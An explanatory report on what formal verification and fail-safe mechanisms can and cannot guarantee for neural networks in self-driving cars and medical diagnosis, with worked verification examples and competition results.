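# Formal verification and fail-safe mechanisms for AI in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis: what can be verified and what cannot

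## What a proof, a test and a fail-safe each provide

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a written property for every input in a stated set. A fail-safe mechanism limits the harm when a system breaks down or encounters a situation it cannot handle. Engineers have long applied both to conventional machines and software. For example, computer-checked proofs cover the CompCert compiler, which turns C programs into machine code, and seL4, a small operating-system core. People wrote the rules in those programs line by line, but the software that steers automated cars and reads medical scans now consists largely of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is much harder to define correct behaviour for a network, let alone prove that the network meets the definition.

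### A driving stack and a diagnostic pipeline

A driving stack is the chain of components that turns sensor readings into motion. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the readings. Perception software finds the lanes and detects vehicles and people, and prediction software estimates where they will go. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns it into steering and braking commands.

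Neural networks can be used at any stage after the sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, uses them for most of the middle stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a second that interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire, and a decoder that takes in both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer is also AI-based, but it applies hard limits from physics and traffic law. Other developers merge the stages into an end-to-end design, in which a single network maps camera pixels to a driving command. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding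 AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which also argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo.

A diagnostic pipeline is shorter than a driving one. A scanner or a patient record supplies an image or measurements, a network turns them into a score between 0 and 1, software compares the score with a threshold, and a clinician acts on the result. Only one stage is a network, but the threshold matters as much as the network, because lowering it flags more healthy people and raising it misses more sick ones.

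The network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows a tiny network with three ReLUs that computes exactly the larger of two numbers. A second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and nobody could tell what it computes by looking at them. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

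### Tests and proofs

Those three tests suggest that the second network also picks the larger number, with an error of at most about 0.2. A proof can cover every pair of numbers between 0 and 10. In that range, the three ReLUs switch on and off in only three combinations. For each combination, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest error must be at a corner of the region where the formula applies. Checking the corners shows that the output is always within 0.86 of the larger number. The worst case is the pair 10 and 0, for which the network returns 10.853, a much larger error than the tests suggested. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that range, such as −3 and −3, for which the network returns 0.07.

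Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the general claim as a formula: for all x in X, ψ(f(x)), where f is the network and ψ the property. Verification programs usually attack it from the other side and search for a counterexample, an input in X that breaks the property. If they can show that none exists, the property holds. A network that acts on the physical world needs one more element, because its effects depend on brakes, roads or kidneys. The full claim then runs:

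*For all inputs in set X, under assumptions A, output property P holds.*

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it checks. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a property that is true. This creates extra work but endangers nobody. An unsound verifier would be dangerous because it could declare a false safety property proved.

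Testing also falls short of proof for networks that steer. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They calculated how far fog, darkness or low sun could push the steering off course at any strength from none to full. On a simulated city road, full-strength fog gave a network trained only in clear conditions a steering bias of 0.69 times the tolerable limit, so a calculation at that strength alone would have found the network within the limit. The worst single strength was 41 per cent, where the bias reached 1.01 times the limit. The calculation also let the strength vary from point to point along the road. Testing ten strengths at each of the 133 points would mean driving 10<sup>133</sup> combinations.

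In the driving test, the simulated car still left its lane on every lap in fog. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate fog strengths, but the laps ran at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the limit. The calculation used separate camera frames, so it may have missed how a small drift changes the frames the car receives afterwards.

Engineers describe that difference with the terms open loop and closed loop. Waymo explains that in an open-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic replays a recording and ignores the automated car's actions. In a closed loop, the car and its surroundings affect each other over time. If the car swerves, other drivers react and the next camera image changes. Verification research is divided in the same way. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that the tools in the field's annual competition analyze networks in isolation,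 as a relation between input and output, while a separate line of research analyzes the network together with the machine it controls.

Road testing tests the car in interaction with real traffic, but it needs enormous distances. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, a developer would have to drive about 6.62 billion kilometres to show an improvement at the 5 per cent significance level. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that on a purely statistical approach the developer must restart the count after even a slight modification. A proof about particular weights also no longer applies when the weights change, though a computer can rerun it.

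### How a correct proof can mislead

Fulton and colleagues work through a small driving proof. A car at position x, moving at speed v, approaches a stop sign at position m and can brake at rate b. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so the proof starts from the condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that the stopping distance fits into the distance left. The controller may brake at any time. It may accelerate only if the car could still stop after a full control interval at maximum acceleration. With a for that acceleration and ε for the interval, the test is

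2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (a + b)(aε² + 2εv).

Under these rules, the car never passes the sign, no matter what the controller chooses or how long the car drives. Here X is the set of starting positions and speeds, P is "the car does not pass m", and A includes the braking rate and the sign's position.

The algebra is still right when the car starts outside X, when A is false or when P is too weak. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that deliver 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 30 metres away, the car starts outside X. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres and A is false. Fulton and colleagues name this reliance on a physical model as one of three weak assumptions in such proofs. The others are that the system already knows where the relevant objects are,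 and that its designer has a complete model of what every other road user might do. P is too weak if it accepts any car that stops before the sign, including one that halts 200 metres short and stays there, or one that brakes so hard that a lorry runs into it from behind.

The closest medical counterpart concerns dosing, not diagnosis. Too much of the antibiotic vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little can leave the infection uncured. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose a dose every twelve hours from the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and the drug's concentration in the blood. It also proves that the concentration never exceeds a toxic limit. The core of the proof is that each dose raises the concentration by no more than the room left below the limit, so the concentration stays within the limit over any number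 of doses.

In the vancomycin study, X covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms, so it excludes a patient who weighs 45 kilograms. A treats the body as one well-mixed volume that absorbs and clears the drug at fixed rates, but kidneys that begin to fail during treatment clear it more slowly. The model also assumes that the patient swallows each dose, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. A network that always answers "zero" satisfies P, even though no patient would receive the drug.

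For a diagnostic network, P is the hardest part to write. Bollig notes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when an image shows a dog, and that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. The same is true of a tumour. Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small, fixed distance of a given input. In *FocusBranch* (2026), which names medical imaging as a use, the distance is the number of altered pixels. Such a proof shows that the answer is stable, but a misreading of the scan may be just as stable. X is also hard to define. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the neighbourhoods that matter have no formal description, so researchers often settle for those around the images in a test set, and those neighbourhoods will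 rarely contain the next patient's scan.

Vehicle designers describe in ordinary language the roads, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic for which they built a system, and call these conditions its operational design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft UN regulation, lists much the same conditions. A proof needs a defined set of camera images, which a phrase like "urban roads in light fog" does not specify. Even when the domain is well defined, the data a model meets in use can differ from the data it was built on, a problem called distribution shift. In Ghalan and colleagues' highway simulation, the network trained in clear conditions kept its lane in clear weather and in fog, but left it at night and in low sun.

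### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A system that will sometimes operate outside the conditions assumed in its proof needs a plan for when that happens. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues found that writers on automated vehicles used the standard fault-tolerance terms loosely, and proposed stricter definitions. They define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. After a fault, a fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system continues at full performance, and a fail-degraded system continues safely at reduced performance.

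Their example is electronic steering with two motors. One motor develops a fault and drops to zero torque, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only some of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The label therefore depends on which fault occurred and how much of the machine counts as the system.

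Switching off a car's driving computer on a motorway leaves the car moving at speed with nothing steering it. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) gives this as the reason for fail-operational designs, in which a backup has to take over the driving within a limited time when deactivation cannot bring the system to a safe state at once. The backup usually has to reach a minimal risk condition, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains as basically where a vehicle stops when it cannot or should not continue the trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition may still carry more risk than is acceptable. For example, the car may have stopped in a live traffic lane.

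Medical diagnosis has no harmless default either. If the pipeline withholds its answer, the patient's disease continues, so the safety of withholding depends on how likely a clinician is to read the case in time. Defaulting to "nothing found" sends sick people home, and defaulting to "refer everyone" puts healthy people through further tests and lengthens the queue for other patients.

These ideas are also difficult to apply to neural networks. The definitions start from a fault, an abnormal condition such as a dead motor, and Stolte and colleagues say that the definitions presume a sufficient specification. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, or overlooks a nodule, is still running as built, so a fallback triggered by a broken part will not start.

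### How much anyone has proved about deployed systems

There is little public evidence that cars on the road or diagnostic devices on the market use formally verified neural networks. Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed, a doctoral researcher at Université Gustave Eiffel in France, said in AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026) that none of the industrial partners he had dealt with in safety-critical work would adopt even small AI functions. He added that his own methods still provide guarantees before operation, not during it.

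*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that all existing verifiers can handle only relatively small networks, far smaller than today's large general-purpose models. Exact methods also need the network's weights, which commercial developers rarely share with outsiders, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes. A developer can verify its own network, but a car combines parts from several companies, sometimes competitors, and *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) points out that some of those parts arrive as black boxes.

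Verification is no further ahead in medicine than in driving. Sirman and colleagues describe neural controllers in safety-critical healthcare as "largely unverified". In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report that exact verification fails on networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray, so their tool samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. *CalCErt* (2026) treats robustness proofs for medical imaging as recent work, at a time when regulators are increasingly approving AI systems.

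The terms used for proofs, tests and fail-safes are easy to misread. Waymo calls its safety "proven, not just promised" and says an onboard layer "verifies" trajectories, but it describes simulation, road data and checks during the drive, with no mathematical proof. In verification research, "certified" means only that a calculated bound stayed under a threshold, and Ghalan and colleagues warn that it does not mean a vehicle is approved for the road. Regulators rely on other evidence, and the global rules for automated driving that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to show good design through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

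A formally verified network may never have been used outside the laboratory, and regulators may authorise a device after testing without any proof. Only a system's record in use can show whether it will hurt someone while working exactly as its designers intended.

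## Proving a property of a single neural network

A verifier for a single network needs the network's weights, a set X of inputs and a property ψ of the outputs. It then searches for a counterexample:

∃x ∈ X: ¬ψ(f(x)).

Tools answer SAT (satisfiable) if one exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, so "unsatisfiable" is the answer a safety engineer hopes for.

Local robustness of an image classifier fits this form. For an image x₀ with label c, X is the box of all images whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The property ψ requires the score for c to stay above the score for every other label j, so f<sub>c</sub>(x) − f<sub>j</sub>(x) > 0 throughout the box. The verifier has to find a positive lower bound for each of these differences, known as margins.

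### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU is "off" when its input is negative and "on" otherwise. A neuron is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input in X, and unstable if it is on for some inputs in X and off for others. Stable neurons are easy to handle because each one is a linear formula. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce up to 2<sup>k</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for a network with 300 unstable neurons.

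Most of those combinations may be impossible, but no known method is guaranteed to find out which without exponential work. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can therefore check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true.

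Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems that turns such formulas into networks with one hidden layer. The layer has one neuron per clause and two per variable, and a network of that size can be built as follows:

- Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). It outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
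- The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- Inputs can also be fractions, which have no meaning in logic. For each variable, the network therefore computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ adds these up.

An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that always ran quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does.

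NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical queries are far easier. Three tools in the 2025 competition settled all 100 of these converted puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The number of unstable neurons often matters more than the size of the network. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows this by rewriting a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

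### A worked example

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and take a network with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. It is true because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, pushes a range through the network layer by layer. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, so the method returns "unknown".

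The looseness comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as independent. For h₁ to equal 1, x₁ must be 1 and x₂ must be 0, while h₂ needs exactly the opposite. Splitting the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂ brings this connection back:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y ≤ 1 everywhere and the property is proved.

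### Logic solvers and integer programs

The first practical verifiers did this splitting with general-purpose solvers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. For a neuron with input z and output h, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. The solver picks one of these cases for some neurons, checks whether the resulting linear inequalities have a solution, and backtracks if they do not.

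Reluplex improved on this by postponing the choices. It first solves the linear inequalities while ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs any neuron whose output is not the ReLU of its input. It splits a neuron into cases only when repeated repairs fail. NeuralSAT, a current tool from George Mason University, also records impossible combinations so that it can skip every later case that contains one. In the worked example, it could record that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive.

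The test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Because those inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write properties about whole regions of flight instead of the area around single data points. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and some queries never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

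Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the same choice in a form that commercial optimisation software can solve. Suppose that the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h = 0. The software can then search for the largest possible y. This gives an exact answer, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of δ variables. Most current tools therefore reserve MILP for small networks or for the last few hard cases. *FocusBranch*, for example, uses MILP only where its own bounds are too loose and it cannot divide the problem further.

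### Linear bounds

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the integer program becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. It no longer describes the ReLU exactly, but it does give a correct upper limit, a straight line:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A method called CROWN encloses every unstable neuron between this line and a lower line λz, whose slope λ can be anything from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines, until only the original inputs remain. This gives two linear formulas, one that the true output cannot exceed and one that it cannot fall below. The largest or smallest value of a linear formula over a box is easy to calculate.

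In the worked example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1) for h₁ and ½(x₂ − x₁ + 1) for h₂. Adding the two lines cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ 1. CROWN therefore proves the property without splitting anything, because it keeps track of the inputs that the two neurons share.

CROWN's advantage over interval bounds grows with network depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks between two graphics processors and had to replace some of the CROWN calculations with interval bounds. With two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds matched ordinary CROWN's almost exactly. With four layers they were off by about 5, and with six layers by more than 700. The six-layer bounds were still sound, but so loose that they could prove hardly anything useful.

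Adjusting the lower slope λ can also tighten the bound. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN adjusts each neuron's slope by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, and keeps the tightest result. Like CROWN, it is sound but incomplete.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can be too loose after a small change to the example. If h₂ is replaced with h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the property to prove becomes h₁ + h₃ ≤ 1.2. The true maximum is again 1, so the property holds, but interval bounds again give 2. The upper lines add up to x₁ + ½, which reaches 1.5, so CROWN also returns "unknown".

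Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting. It splits one neuron into cases, recalculates the bounds in each case, and splits again only where the bounds are still too loose:

1. With h₁ off, only h₃ remains. Its upper line is ½(x₁ + x₂), which is at most 1. This case is finished.
2. With h₁ on, the bound is (x₁ − x₂) + ½(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. This case needs another split.
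3. With h₁ and h₃ both on, the sum is exactly 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.
4. With h₁ on and h₃ off, the sum is exactly x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1.

The proof needed three cases instead of four because a single linear bound settled both cases with h₁ off. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, such shortcuts can determine whether the calculation finishes in seconds or does not finish in any practical time. The method is complete, meaning that it always gives a definite answer if the search runs to the end.

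The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does this splitting on graphics processors. Each split creates a constraint, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, that should also tighten the bounds for all the other neurons. Earlier tools accounted for the constraint by solving a separate linear program for each case. α,β-CROWN instead gives each constraint an adjustable multiplier, β, and tunes it together with the slopes. The calculation then consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

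Tools can also divide the inputs instead of the neurons, which works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. *FocusBranch* applies the idea to pixels. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> ways to choose five pixels from a 28 by 28 image, so it groups the choices and divides a group only when the bounds for the whole group fail to prove the property. On fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, it verified 87.2 per cent of the candidate images against changes to up to five pixels, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best earlier tool.

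### Results of the annual competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in one benchmark may normally total at most six hours. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

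The penalty matters for tools that rely on sampling. SobolBox, an entry from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, tests many well-spread inputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation near the most extreme outputs. On the converted logic puzzles, it found 10 counterexamples and gave 33 wrong answers, scoring −4,850 points.

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4, CORA with 987.2, NNV with 796.4, nnenum with 740.3 and SobolBox with 593.3. NNV and nnenum change places if the organisers allow for tiny rounding differences between computers.

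α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95 per cent. All 124 that it left open came from image classification. The table shows its results on a selection of benchmarks from both tracks, as Kaulen and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
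| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
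| ViT | Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG16 | Image classification, 1 network | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 43 of 45 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN settled every query on it, but some of those queries change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and were much harder. They contain operations more complicated than ReLU, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had already removed the images that a simple linear bound could verify. The team also filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images in a similar way, so the success rates in those rows are lower than they would be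 on randomly chosen images.

A query also counts as "settled" when the tool finds a counterexample. For the road signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 queries and proved the property for none. The three networks classified between 82 and 96 per cent of German test signs correctly. The queries allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, with nine queries at each level. Since only two queries remained open, at least seven of the nine with the smallest change must have had counterexamples.

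Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, including one on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points, and settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular queries (94 per cent). Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5.

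One 2026 entry, SuperSimple, roughly shows how much branch and bound contributes. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without using branch and bound if they fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 queries in 2026, compared with 129 the year before, though the images may have differed. The organisers also added a harder benchmark of queries about six image classifiers that its proposer had trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had been run on 60,000 queries about these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. The benchmark deliberately included many of the slow queries, and the tool settled 38 of its 60.

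Training a network for robustness can also reduce its accuracy. One of the six networks classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent of all the images would still be classified correctly if each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, classified only 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. That accuracy would be too low for use in a car or a clinic, even with proofs.

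### How large a network the tools can handle

Memory is one limit on network size. CROWN, which gave very loose bounds in deeper networks, has to keep the network's weights and its matrices of coefficients on a graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested it on a network with 4,096 inputs, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and more than a billion weights. Calculating the bounds took 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two when the matrices were divided between them.

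Their alternative divides only the stored weights across processors and reassembles each layer just before it is used. The bounds are identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory falls by 34 to 39 per cent on networks with wide layers. They used this method to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks. In branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, and the method does not divide the slopes. Adding processors also does not stop the number of cases from growing exponentially.

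Tumlin and colleagues extended the NNV tool to video, three-dimensional scans and networks that work on graphs, but the networks remain modest in size. In one test, they used a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers and about 1.6 million weights. They asked whether its answers would stay the same after small changes to the weights of one layer, such as those from storing each weight with 8 bits. NNV proved this for 69 of 100 images, while the better of two earlier methods proved it for 13. The answer for the other 31 images is unknown.

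Developers publish few figures on the perception networks in production cars, so a direct comparison is difficult, but the competition's object-detection benchmark gives some idea of the gap. It uses a version of YOLOv2, a detector that draws boxes around the objects in an image, with the main part of the network replaced by a much smaller one to make verification easier. Its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 input values. A single full-HD colour frame has about 6.2 million, and an automated car combines several cameras with other sensors. Even on the reduced detector, α,β-CROWN left 11 of 72 queries unresolved in 2025.

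The property was also weaker than a driver would want, because it required only that at least one box still identify the original object after the image changed. A detector could satisfy it while reporting a pedestrian who is not there, which might make the car brake for no reason.

### What a local robustness proof covers

The neighbourhoods in local robustness proofs are very small in practical terms. Suppose a proof covers changes of up to 2 in every colour value of a photograph, on a scale of 0 to 255. Moving the picture one pixel to the left changes many values near the edges of objects by far more than that, so the proof does not cover the shifted picture, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Fog and low sun change an image even more.

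Some benchmarks define the neighbourhood in physical terms instead. MetaRoom, a benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors, tests whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries. However, typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera would move from vibration alone.

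A network that gives the same wrong answer for an image and all nearby images may pass or fail a local robustness check, depending on how researchers define robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin define it by the correct label, so a network that misclassifies the original image fails. *FocusBranch* defines it by the label that the network itself predicts, so a network that classifies a tumour as harmless can pass if it classifies every nearby image as harmless too. The stricter definition can be applied only to images that someone has already labelled. Nobody yet knows the correct label for a new patient's scan, so a robustness check on it can only test whether the network's prediction stays the same for nearby images.

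Stability may be the wrong property to verify. Suppose a verifier proves that changing five or fewer pixels cannot alter a network's answer of "healthy" on a particular scan. If an early lesion would change only that many pixels, the proof also guarantees that the network would miss it.

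## Proving that a neural controller avoids collisions

A robustness proof covers one calculation by a network, but a controller repeats its calculation many times during a drive. A proof that the car avoids collisions must therefore cover the closed loop, including the car's motion and other traffic.

Researchers prove that a neural controller avoids collisions in two main ways. They can calculate every state the car could reach over the next few seconds, or they can show that each decision leaves the car able to avoid a collision. The second method covers a drive of any length. Both work best when the controller receives a handful of numbers, such as speeds and distances, instead of camera images.

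### Reachable sets

The reachable set contains all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. For a car following another, a state consists of the distance between the cars and their speeds. If the reachable set for the next five seconds contains no state in which the cars touch, they cannot collide in that time.

Tools can rarely calculate this set exactly, so they calculate a larger set that certainly contains it. They alternate between the network and the car:

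1. Take the set of possible current states and use bound propagation to find the range of commands that the network could give.
2. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the car could pass through before the next command.
3. Take the states at the end of that interval as the new starting set, and repeat.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes one round as g(B) ⊆ [l, u]. B is a box of current states, g is the combined effect of the controller and the physics, and l and u are the corners of a new box that contains every possible next state.

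The calculated set includes every state the system can reach, so the method is sound. However, the tool also adds states that the system cannot reach. If the set contains a collision, it may come from these added states, so the result is "unknown".

The extra states can accumulate quickly. Suppose a car's following distance is wrong by up to 1 metre in either direction, and the controller corrects half of the error at each step. If x is the error and u is the correction, then u = −0.5x and the new error is x + u, which is half of x. A tool that stores only a range for each variable has x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it calculates that x + u is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the true error is at most a millimetre, but the calculated range extends 58 metres in either direction.

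The range grows because interval bounds ignore the connection between the error and the correction, as they do inside a network. Linear bounds keep that connection, so adding a correction of −0.5x to an error of x gives 0.5x, and the calculated range halves as it should. But real networks and motion are not linear, so each formula needs an error margin, and each step starts from a set that already includes the margins of the earlier steps.

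Dividing the starting states into smaller boxes reduces the margins, but dividing each of just four variables into ten parts already gives 10,000 boxes.

### What the tools can prove

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools that verify neural controllers in a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks.

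One benchmark is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows the car when it is behind slower traffic. The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. It outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds.

At the start, the following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The lead car is 79 to 100 metres ahead and travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, then starts to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, this minimum is 52 metres. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved in 3.2 seconds that the distance stays above the minimum. The other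 three tools also proved this, in 0.1 to 2.9 seconds.

However, the starting ranges are narrow. Covering all pairs of speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second with ranges of this width would take 10,000 proofs, or about nine hours at CORA's pace, if they all succeeded. The lead car also brakes much more gently than it would in an emergency stop, and it is still travelling at about 23 metres per second when the five seconds end. The proof does not cover what happens if it keeps braking after that.

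Other benchmarks were harder, as this selection of results from Sasaki and colleagues shows.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | proved in 3.2 s | proved in 2.9 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | proved in 2.3 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | not proved |
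| Quadrotor drone | 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | unknown |
| CartPole | 10 s | proved in 227 s for a smaller starting set | unknown | no result |
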